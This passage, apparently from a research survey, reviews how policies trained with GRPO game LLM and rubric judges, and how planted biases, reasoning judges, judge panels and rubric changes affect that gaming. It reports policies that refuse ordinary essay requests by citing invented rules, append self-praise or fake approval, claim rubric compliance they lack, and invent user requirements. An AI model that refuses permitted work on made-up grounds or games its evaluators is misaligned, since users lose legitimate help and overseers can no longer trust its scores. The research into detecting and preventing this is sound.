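GRPO's scoring helps explain the difference. Suppose the judge accepts a fraction *q* of a group of eight answers, giving 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The average reward is *q*, and the standard deviation is √(8*q*(1 − *q*)/7). GRPO's standardised reward for an accepted answer, called its advantage, is then

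$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Each accepted answer has an advantage of 1.62 if the judge accepts two of the eight answers, and 0.54 if it accepts six. In the actual runs, an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

Training also penalizes a pattern when the judge rejects it. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability *f*, the pattern's average advantage is *f* − *q* divided by the same standard deviation, so training reinforces it only when *f* is greater than *q*. Early in the runs, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of all responses to hard problems and 64% of responses to easy ones. A pattern accepted 60% of the time would have an average advantage of 0.90 on the hard problems and −0.08 on the easy ones. Honest attempts do better on average on easy problems, which would explain why some patterns with exposures as high as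 9.4 never spread there.

The hard and easy sets also drew on different mixtures of problem collections, and every run used problems from more than one collection. The gap in acceptance rates persisted among problems from one collection, which makes the mixture a less likely explanation.

Studies of agents have found a similar pattern. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five models puzzle games with planted loopholes, and most of them cheated more as the games became harder. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on standard tasks but cheated on 1.8% and 1.2% of harder versions. Neither study trained models on the tasks, so group-relative scoring during the test can't have caused the cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* links it to the length of the honest solution, which took a median of 23 tool calls on the harder tasks and 12 on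 the standard ones.

Developers have good reason to include hard questions in training, because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every answer passes. But a single false acceptance has the largest effect on those same questions.

### A known bias added to a clean judge

Rubric judges seldom face a lone punctuation mark. Their flaws are more often mild preferences, several of which may operate at once, and the true quality of an open-ended answer is unknown. Wang and colleagues avoided some of this difficulty with CHERRL, a training environment that adds one known bias to an otherwise ordinary rubric judge:

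$$\text{reward} = \text{clean score} + 0.5\,b$$

The bonus indicator *b* is 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. The four features were particular words, a warm closing phrase, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed layout. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions from HealthBench and on instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct. They did a separate run for each feature on each dataset, eight in total. Qwen3.5-27B supplied both the clean score and the bonus. The clean score comes from an LLM judge with its own biases, but in a small check it differed from human scores by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

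Separating the two parts of the reward lets the researchers date the onset of hacking. They define it as the first step at which the average gap between the full reward and the clean score has reached a threshold and the feature appears in a minimum share of the highest-scoring answers. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that about a fifth of all answers have the feature. The researchers tried 12 pairs of thresholds, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15% to 30%, and used the step that came up most often.

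They then asked whether features that went with good answers spread sooner. Using only the first 60 steps, before any hacking, they calculated an odds ratio for each feature. If 20% of successful answers and 30% of unsuccessful ones have a feature, its odds ratio is

$$\frac{0.2/0.8}{0.3/0.7} \approx 0.58$$

A value of 1 means the feature is equally common in both groups, and a higher value means it is more common in successful answers.

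| Feature rewarded | Dataset | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm closing | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
| Fixed layout | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |

The three features with the highest odds ratios spread first, and self-praise, which was more common in poor answers, spread last. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, but it is based on six runs. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and conclude that the relationship holds, but their figures are less clear. With both bonuses, the fixed layout had a higher odds ratio than the particular words on HealthBench, yet it began to spread about 180 to 190 steps later.

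The fixed layout may be harder to produce, which could explain part of that delay. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the fixed layout 66% of the time and each of the other three at least 95% of the time. After onset, the layout also spread more slowly than the other features.

No hacking appeared in the remaining two runs, which rewarded warm closings on VerInstruct and the fixed layout on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest this was because the policy rarely wrote those features on those tasks. In Lyu and colleagues' terms, a feature can have almost no exposure even if it earns a bonus every time it appears. Warm closings were the first feature to spread on medical questions, where reassurance is common.

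### Why compatible features spread early

Both experiments suggest that training picks up a feature of form early if the policy already uses it in good answers. A good answer with the feature earns both the legitimate reward and the undeserved bonus, so the update reinforces the feature along with the answer. If a feature appears mostly in bad answers, the bonus must first outweigh their low scores. The CHERRL results support only a modest version of this claim, because the features that spread early had odds ratios close to 1, meaning they were compatible with good answers but not reliable signs of them.

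The same compatibility seems to affect how much harm a flaw does. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on decimal arithmetic with a checker that was accurate except that it accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was a polite opening, the model put it in front of its usual working. When it was the name of a programming language, the model wrote code that it could not run and invented the output. Gupta and Joshi give the accuracy as 64.3% with the polite opening and 0.6% with the language name, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a perfect checker. They also report that the loss of accuracy tracked the word's initial frequency multiplied by the advantage it brought, which is much like exposure.

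CHERRL shows a similar difference. Training on HealthBench without a planted bias raised the benchmark score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score ended at 43.2 with a bonus for warm closings and at 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise. Self-praise also did the most damage on the instruction-following test. The features that spread early were therefore less harmful, but the warm closing still removed nearly all of the benefit of training.

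A generic feature can also earn credit on many questions. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, isolated this effect with a tiny model that answered 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer, so its error rate never changed. The researchers varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the accepted responses. After training, their share was 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer and 16% when all 64 problems shared one.

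The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on the others. Training reverses this on problems where the checker rejects the answer, but not if the checker accepts it everywhere. Runs varied widely around the 16% average, and whether hacking rose above its starting level depended on the learning rate. But at every learning rate at which training worked, there was more hacking when more problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. A judge's general preferences may therefore spread more easily than its gaps in knowledge, because a warm closing or a heading can appear in an answer to any question, whereas a specific factual error usually fits only one.

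### Finding the onset in a training log

Developers outside such experiments can't split the reward into clean and biased parts, so Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that detects the bias from an ordinary training log. The agent has access to the prompts, answers, total scores, rubrics and step numbers, but not the clean score or the identity of the planted feature. It compares early and late answers, proposes what may have changed, measures how common the change is at different steps, and narrows down when it began.

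The best version identified hacking in all six affected runs. Its estimate was within 16 steps of the reference onset in five of them. It was 82 steps late in the fixed-layout run, where the feature spread gradually and different thresholds put the onset anywhere from step 301 to step 443. The average error was 20 steps, and checking a run cost about five US cents. A general coding agent using the same model had an average error of 33 steps. A simpler monitor that read three answers at each of 16 steps, without comparing steps, missed hacking in three of the six runs.

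The test doesn't show how well the detector would work as an alarm. The agent read each log after training had finished, when answers from late in the run made the feature obvious. The evaluation also left out the two runs without hacking, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. The agent sometimes got the timing nearly right but the cause wrong. In the run that rewarded particular words on HealthBench, it was only five steps off but named growing length as the main problem.

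## Whether judges that reason resist being gamed

A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a score can still be gamed in training. In a direct test, a small policy learned to fool its reasoning judge with outputs that also fooled two larger models. Reasoning does make judges more accurate and harder to bias on fixed sets of answers, which is why it is an obvious remedy to try when training exploits a judge's mistakes.

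### Reasoning on fixed sets of answers

Some open models can either answer immediately or think first, so experimenters can compare the two modes in the same model. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared them in small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs labeled to show which answer is better. The table shows the results for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters. Consistency measures how well its verdicts held up against a change that shouldn't affect them.

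| Qwen3-4B as judge | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Accuracy on difficult chat | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy on safety | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Accuracy on reasoning problems | 77.1% | 96.1% |
| Consistency when the answers swap places | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Consistency when the worse answer is padded | 73.9% | 83.5% |
| Consistency when told that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |

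Thinking took 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation. On safety, a detailed rubric without thinking scored even higher (95.3%). The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on difficult chat and safety even when it reasoned, which is worse than random guessing.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison on three benchmarks, using Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. The gains from reasoning were largest in mathematics and coding. They were small on safety and factual knowledge, and reasoning sometimes made the judge worse. In the cases the researchers examined, reasoning helped when the judge had steps to check and hurt when the judge brought in irrelevant considerations. Reasoning may therefore help least on open-ended questions, where developers most need LLM judges.

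Feng and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B gave more consistent verdicts at higher reasoning effort, though they call the improvement minor. Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy here, since a judge that always preferred answers with headings would be perfectly consistent.

In all these tests, nobody had optimised the answers against the judge.

### Larger judges without reasoning

A developer could also use a larger judge that doesn't reason. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on school mathematics against seven judges. Each judge received the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and the reward depended on how much more likely it was to output "yes" than "no". To compare the judges fairly, Wang set each one's cutoff so that it accepted 80% of right answers before training.

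| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After 100–150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 43% | 99% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% |

Within each family, the larger judge was harder to game, but even the best judge ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers. Size alone doesn't predict resistance well, because the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters accepted anywhere from 47% to 89% of wrong answers.

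Wang also trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters. Rewarding it for correct answers raised its accuracy on new problems by 5.4 percentage points, but rewarding it for a judge's approval produced no detectable gain with any of the judges. In one solution, the policy correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted this solution, though it would have caught the error by redoing the sum.

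### Policies trained against judges that reason

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and Yale, is the most direct test of reasoning judges in training. Like Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models, it uses a large model as the gold-standard judge in place of humans. That model is GPT-OSS-120B, which Mahmoud and colleagues used as their strong training judge. It scored answers to a broad mix of requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores.

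The judges without reasoning learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its score, a method called distillation. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scores close to the gold judge's. If the gold score is *s* and the judge predicts *ŝ*, the reward is

$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

so a judge that is three points off still earns 0.89. In practice this second stage mainly taught the judges to finish their replies in the right format.

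Liu and colleagues then used each judge to train three policies with GRPO: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests at intervals during training. The table shows, for some of the judges, their agreement with the gold judge before this training (100 is perfect and 0 is chance) and what happened to the policies trained with them.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
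|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then collapse |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rise, then collapse |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Rise, then collapse |
| 8B, low reasoning effort | 79.9 | Severe reward hacking |
| 8B, medium reasoning effort | 86.0 | Better, but below high effort |
| 4B, high reasoning effort | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| 8B, high reasoning effort | 89.3 | Keep rising |

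A judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed answers did not predict whether policies trained on it would hack the reward. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, yet its policies ended in reward hacking. Every other policy trained on a judge without reasoning did too, at all four judge sizes from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most of these policies reached the top score of 9 with their training judge while their scores from the gold judge fell. With a larger training judge, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric that the gold judge had written for each request didn't prevent the fall, and neither did penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point.

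How much reasoning helped depended on its length, the judge's size and whether the judge had been trained to judge. The low-effort judge wrote an average of 43 tokens before scoring, the medium-effort judge 200 and the high-effort judge 982, and the policies scored higher with the gold judge as the reasoning got longer. A reasoning judge with 1.7 billion parameters still led to reward hacking, though it was milder. Qwen3-4B, used with reasoning but without training as a judge, improved the policies only a little.

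With the two best judges, the gold judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. On the scores alone, the experiment looks like a success for reasoning judges.

### What the high-scoring policy had learned

The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay, by citing an invented rule against them. It then added text that praised the refusal as correct, presented as if it came from outside the answer. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs and found the same strategy in all of them.

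The gold judge gave the essay refusal full marks. In its written reasoning, it accepted the invented rule as real and concluded that a refusal was the right response. The inference was reasonable, but the rule came from the answer being judged. The judge already had instructions to look for answers designed to win a high score. Liu and colleagues rewrote those instructions several times to target this behaviour, but the judge still missed it.

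The policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. It scored 89.6% on the creative-writing set, compared with 89.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5, both far more capable models. It scored only 39.1% on the set of hard technical and other questions. The two Qwen policies did worse on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models.

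A judge that compares answers in pairs was no safer. Llama-3.1-8B trained against a pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard questions, about the same as OpenAI's o3. The trained model made up requirements that its own answer met and the other answer might not, and added them to the user's request. GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's own. Training with pairwise comparisons took about six times as long, so the researchers trained only one model this way.

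### Why a second judge's approval meant so little

A reference judge reveals gaming only if it rejects outputs that the training judge wrongly accepts. If both judges wrongly accept the same outputs, both scores rise, just as they would if the answers had improved. Agreement between the two judges therefore cannot rule out gaming, although Mahmoud and colleagues' reference panel did reveal gaming of a weak judge.

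Distillation may have made the problem worse. The 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge about as well with distillation (85.9) as without it (85.1), but only with distillation did the policies learn tricks that the gold judge rewarded rather than marked down. The smaller judge had probably copied the gold judge's blind spots along with its reasoning, so a policy that fooled the smaller judge could also fool the gold judge. Copying can't explain GPT-4.1's verdicts, because GPT-4.1 played no part in the training. It might share blind spots with GPT-OSS-120B because both come from the same company, but models from different companies can share them too.

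Zhou measured how far they extend by taking answers from the Qwen model described earlier, which trained on its own verdicts, and giving them to a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges. The panel accepted an answer only if all three judges did. The model had never trained against the Llama or Gemma judge.

| Answers accepted by all three judges | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 74.9% | 63.8% |
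| Wrong answers | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Before training, unanimous approval from a panel of three model families raised the chance that an answer was right from about 20% to 30%. After training, it raised that chance only to 22%, which made it almost worthless as evidence. These figures come from the mildest of three runs. Using the panel's verdict as the training reward didn't solve the problem.

Correlation between the judges' errors was only part of the problem. Even if the three judges had erred independently at the same individual rates, they would have unanimously accepted 47% of the wrong answers after training. The policy had learned to write wrong answers that each judge accepted on its own.

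The order in which a judge reasons can matter more than how much it reasons. When Zhou asked the judge to solve each problem itself and compare the results, it accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted 1.2%. A judge can only do this when the question has a definite answer, unlike an essay prompt, and when it can usually find that answer by itself.

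### Panels of judges and the errors they share

Panels are supposed to work because different judges make different mistakes. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, their average vote is only as precise as that of a smaller number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven companies. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. There were 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this number above 2.6.

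The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. With independent judges that had the same error rates, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors were independent. Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

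Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Judges that reason may therefore be less useful as checks on one another, at least on this task.

More capable judges don't make more independent errors either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 answer pairs from RewardBench. Their average accuracy was 92%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Because there were so few errors, a few wrong labels in the benchmark could explain some of this overlap, since three good judges would all disagree with a wrong label.

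The errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. Combining six leading models with five open ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The effect on accuracy depended on the task:

| Judges | RewardBench, majority correct | Safety comparisons, majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Six leading models | 90.0% | 67.3% |
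| Six leading and five open models | 91.5% | 71.3% |

Adding weaker judges brought in different errors, but also more of them. On RewardBench, the three strongest models did better without the others.

Judges that work differently can still share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared LLM judges with two classifiers that output probabilities for each rubric verdict and write no reasoning. On the 84 most confident errors that one classifier, Jev, made on criteria with graded levels, three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. The figure was 97.2% with high reasoning effort and 94.8% with more expensive models from the same companies. Many of these items had also divided the human raters, who may have followed conventions that the rubrics left out. No jury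 of judges significantly outperformed its best member in any of the tests.

Panels can still make verdicts slightly more consistent. Feng and colleagues tested two panels of three models each. When the answers swapped places, the panels changed 2% to 13% fewer verdicts than their best members did. Having copies of one model debate the answers often made verdicts less consistent. For Qwen3-4B, debate raised the share of inconsistent verdicts on easy comparisons from 13% to 33%.

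## Changes to rubrics and rewards that reduce gaming

A policy trained with a stronger judge or a panel still optimizes against a fixed target, so several research groups have changed the rubric or the reward formula instead. Most of these changes raise scores from judges not used in training, but there is much less evidence that they make the policy's conclusions more accurate.

### Dropping criteria at random

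A fixed rubric rewards the same criteria at every training step. Many are generic, such as "well-organized", so a policy that learns to open every answer with a tidy summary can earn the same point on thousands of prompts. *Rubric Dropout* makes such tricks earn reward less reliably. At each step, the training program drops a new random selection of each prompt's criteria, usually 30% or 50% of them, from the weighted sum, but always keeps at least three. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method adds no judge calls.

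Suppose one answer beats its rivals by 4 points on a single criterion, and another beats them by 1 point on each of four criteria. If the program independently drops each criterion half the time, both answers lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. Broad improvement therefore gives a steadier reward signal than exploiting a single criterion. The paper presents this argument as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

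In the experiments, Qwen3 models of three sizes were trained on medical and scientific prompts from RubricHub. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, was the reference judge. The table shows the reference judge's average scores late in training, from steps 400 to 600.

| Test | Model size | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
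| HealthBench-Hard | 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| | 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| | 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| ResearchQA | 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| | 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| | 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the 8-billion-parameter model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. In medicine, the peaks were almost the same (31.2 and 31.5), so a developer who stopped the run without dropout at its peak would have done almost as well. Dropout is most useful when the developer has no stronger judge or signal, such as the self-internalization gap, to identify that peak.

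The medical gains could be due to chance. The largest, 3.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, comes from a run that scored 26.2. A second run with the same settings scored 23.1, slightly below the run without dropout. If identical runs can differ by 3 points, only the gains of 5 to 7 points on ResearchQA are larger than the variation between runs. The recommended dropout range of 30% to 50% is also based on single medical runs, in which 40% dropout scored barely higher than no dropout (28.5 against 28.2) and 60% scored lower (27.7).

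Rubrics often state one requirement several times in different words. If two criteria state the same requirement, ordinary dropout that drops each one half the time removes both only a quarter of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording before training and drops each group as a unit, so the requirement disappears half the time. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six reported comparisons. However, the 2.8-point gain comes from the setting with repeated runs, where ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher in the earlier pair of runs.

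Dropout can't supply a criterion that the rubric lacks. It also drops the item for the right conclusion as often as any other, so at a rate of 50% that item is missing from about half of the updates. *Rubric Dropout* lists exempting essential criteria as a possible extension but doesn't test it.

### Attacking a rubric before training

Some omissions in a rubric are easy to find by trying to exploit them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the name of the capital gives this answer full marks.

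The RubricArmor system has one model write an answer that should earn full marks despite a serious defect. A verifier grades the answer, and if it meets every criterion, a separate judge decides whether the defect is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer agrees that the revision has preserved the other valid criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision. *ImpossibleRubrics* used a similar attack to test rubrics rather than repair them.

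Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics by having GPT-4.1-mini apply them to pairs of answers in which the better one was known. The repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics a model wrote directly from the question and 74.0% for the best alternative method. The figure was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects and didn't write an answer. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so the gain didn't come from longer rubrics.

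Yang and colleagues also trained three small policies on 2,000 prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the final judge. For the weakest policy, Qwen2.5-3B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, was 24.3% with repaired rubrics and 18.2% with unrepaired ones. For the strongest, Qwen3-4B, the rates were 42.4% and 41.7%. The evidence about gaming is indirect. They infer that gaming decreased because their method kept its lead after corrections for length and style.

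The repair takes many model calls per rubric, but it runs only once, before training. Which defects it covers depends on what the attacker can generate and on the quality judge, whose mistakes can end up in the rubric. The attacker also can't predict which defects the policy will produce often enough for training to reinforce.

### Updating the rubric during training

A developer can instead revise the rubric as defects appear. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) compares answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version. For each of eight pairs, OpenAI's o3-mini lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the program adds about eight new criteria to the human-written ones before the policy update. One of them rewards answers that avoid "over-specification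 and over-enumeration".

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, with the policy from the previous step as the earlier version. The researchers trained one copy of the model on general prompts for AlpacaEval and another on expert prompts for GPQA-Diamond and the school mathematics set GSM8K. The "universal" criteria are a fixed set of general requirements added to every prompt.

| Rubric | AlpacaEval wins | Wins adjusted for length | GPQA-Diamond accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
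|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 46.4% | 28.0% | 36.2% | 79.9% |
| With universal criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% | 36.6% | 80.1% |
| With criteria added during training | 55.0% | 30.4% | 38.1% | 80.5% |

The new criteria raised the raw win rate by 8.6 points but the length-adjusted win rate by only 2.4, which suggests that longer answers account for much of the raw gain. After the adjustment, the universal criteria did almost as well as the new ones. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is about four questions out of 198.

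*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) addresses a related problem, which is that a policy may improve until all its answers pass the old criteria and the score no longer distinguishes them. In DynamicRubric, a rubric-writing model reads eight answers from the current policy and writes criteria to distinguish them. If a share *v* of the answers passes a criterion, the rubric writer receives a reward of *v*(1 − *v*) for it, which is 0.25 when four of the eight pass and zero when all do. Because a criterion about headings could split the answers as evenly as one about accuracy, the writer receives a second reward when its criteria also put a separate list of ranked answers in the right order.

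Rubrics from an 8-billion-parameter writer trained this way produced a better policy than fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter model, with AlpacaEval win rates of 67.1% versus 58.5%. The judge was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and DynamicRubric also came first when GPT-4.1 regraded the answers. In a second round of training, a writer updated on the current policy's answers helped more than the outdated writer, which supports the idea that rubrics become less useful as the policy changes. *RARE* (2026) isolated the effect of one revision by training for 20 steps from the same checkpoint with either the old or the revised rubric. The revised rubric led to higher scores in all three video production styles tested.

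These methods take more compute than random dropout. DynamicRubric took 3.0 times as many GPU hours as training with a simple rule-based reward. Fixed rubrics took 2.5 times as many, not counting the work of writing them. In a comparison in *EvoRubrics* (2026), each training step needed 32 judge calls with fixed rubrics, 40 with Rezaei and colleagues' method, and about 80 with the paper's own method.

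Revising a rubric can also give form more weight. In *AMARIS* (2026), answers to a chemistry question were correct but repeated the final equation under several headings. The revised rubric gave 1.0 point for a correct final answer and 3.5 for presenting the final answer in a single, complete block. If the judge also gives the 3.5 points to wrong answers, a wrong answer in one block could outscore a correct answer that repeats itself.

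### Criteria written against gaming

Developers can prohibit some common tricks in advance. In early training runs for *AdvancedIF* (2025), the policy began adding statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge scored the answers as if these statements were true. The researchers added two criteria to every rubric, requiring a clean answer without long self-evaluation and a complete last sentence. They report that this solved the problem and that the statements and overlong answers returned in a run without the two criteria. However, they give examples rather than rates. They also trained the judge on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from 0.52 to 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That was about as good as o3-mini, but it required human labels for thousands of prompts.

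Self-praise seems to recur when models are trained on rubrics. Rezaei and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues, in their work on Rubric Anchors, found answers that described their own advice as the most relevant. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports answers that claimed to satisfy the rubric when the required derivation was missing. By step 600 of that run, all eight answers earned full marks on 41% of prompts, so the rubric score could no longer rank them. When regrading such answers, the researchers required the judge to quote the text that satisfied each content criterion. This rule should also catch cases where a judge treats implied content as stated, a common error in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. However, *OPD Before RL* used the rule to measure gaming, not as a training reward.

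The evidence on penalties is mixed. Gunjal and colleagues saw no benefit from criteria for common mistakes, and RubricHub got better results without penalties. But those penalties were guesses made before training. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trained a research assistant, a model wrote new criteria during training by comparing the policy's current answers. When the policy began to include irrelevant Python code, new criteria penalised it, and the code became less common than in a run with a fixed rubric. A penalty probably works better when it targets a fault that the policy actually has and that a judge can easily recognise.

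*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) turns such penalties into vetoes. At each step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with a good answer that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. If the policy's answer satisfies a criterion only superficially, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a new one that prohibits the trick. Any answer that breaks an added prohibition scores zero overall. If the judge finds no trick, it uses the most important difference between the two answers to sharpen the rubric.

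Qwen2.5-72B judged the answers during training, and Gemini 3 Pro compared the policy's answers with GPT-4.1's. Li and colleagues report that CARE was the only method they tested whose win rate kept improving through all 300 steps. CARE requires a reliable model answer for every prompt and an extra comparison at each step.

### Correctness as a gate

A developer can apply the same veto to wrong conclusions, so that an answer earns credit for its form only if its conclusion passes a check. Ordinary weights don't withhold that credit. For example, Gunjal and colleagues tell their rubric-writing model that an answer is invalid if it lacks an essential item, but they give essential items a weight of 5, compared with 3 or 4 for important ones.

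The warfarin rubric from the discussion of rubric training shows the difference. Advising against ibuprofen was worth 3 of its 10 points. The short answer gave that advice, while the long one covered every topic but gave the wrong advice.

| Scoring rule | Short, right answer | Long, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice worth 3 points | 5/10 = 0.50 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Right advice worth 5 points | 7/12 = 0.58 | 6/12 = 0.50 |
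| Worth 5 points, with four more one-point topics | 7/16 = 0.44 | 10/16 = 0.63 |
| Gate, original rubric | 5/10 = 0.50 | 0 |
| Gate, with four more one-point topics | 5/14 = 0.36 | 0 |

Adding topics to the rubric can make the heavier weight on correct advice too small, but it doesn't affect the gate, which scores every wrong answer zero. A weight greater than all the others combined would also always rank a right answer above a wrong one, but it would fail when every answer in a GRPO group is wrong. None of them earns the points for correct advice, so the weight doesn't affect their order, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels any change in scale. Training then favours the best-presented wrong answer as strongly as before. With the gate, every answer in such a group scores zero, so the policy learns nothing from it.

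That protection is also the gate's main drawback. On hard questions, where most groups may contain no right answer, a gated reward gives the policy little to learn from. A solution with one slip in its last line scores the same as nonsense. The checker's mistakes also matter more. If it wrongly rejects the advice in an otherwise perfect answer, the score falls from 1.0 to 0.70 under the original weights and to zero under the gate. If it wrongly accepts bad advice, the answer keeps all its credit for form. A gate is therefore safest when a program or a reference answer decides whether it opens, but an essay or a research plan may have no single conclusion to check.

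*StructReward* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, uses a softer gate:

$$R = 0.10\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{right}} + 0.75\,R_{\text{right}}\,R_{\text{steps}}\,(1 + 0.15\,R_{\text{consistent}})$$

If each part runs from 0 to 1, a wrong answer earns at most 0.10, even with perfect steps. A correctly formatted right answer earns between 0.35 and 1.21, depending on its steps.

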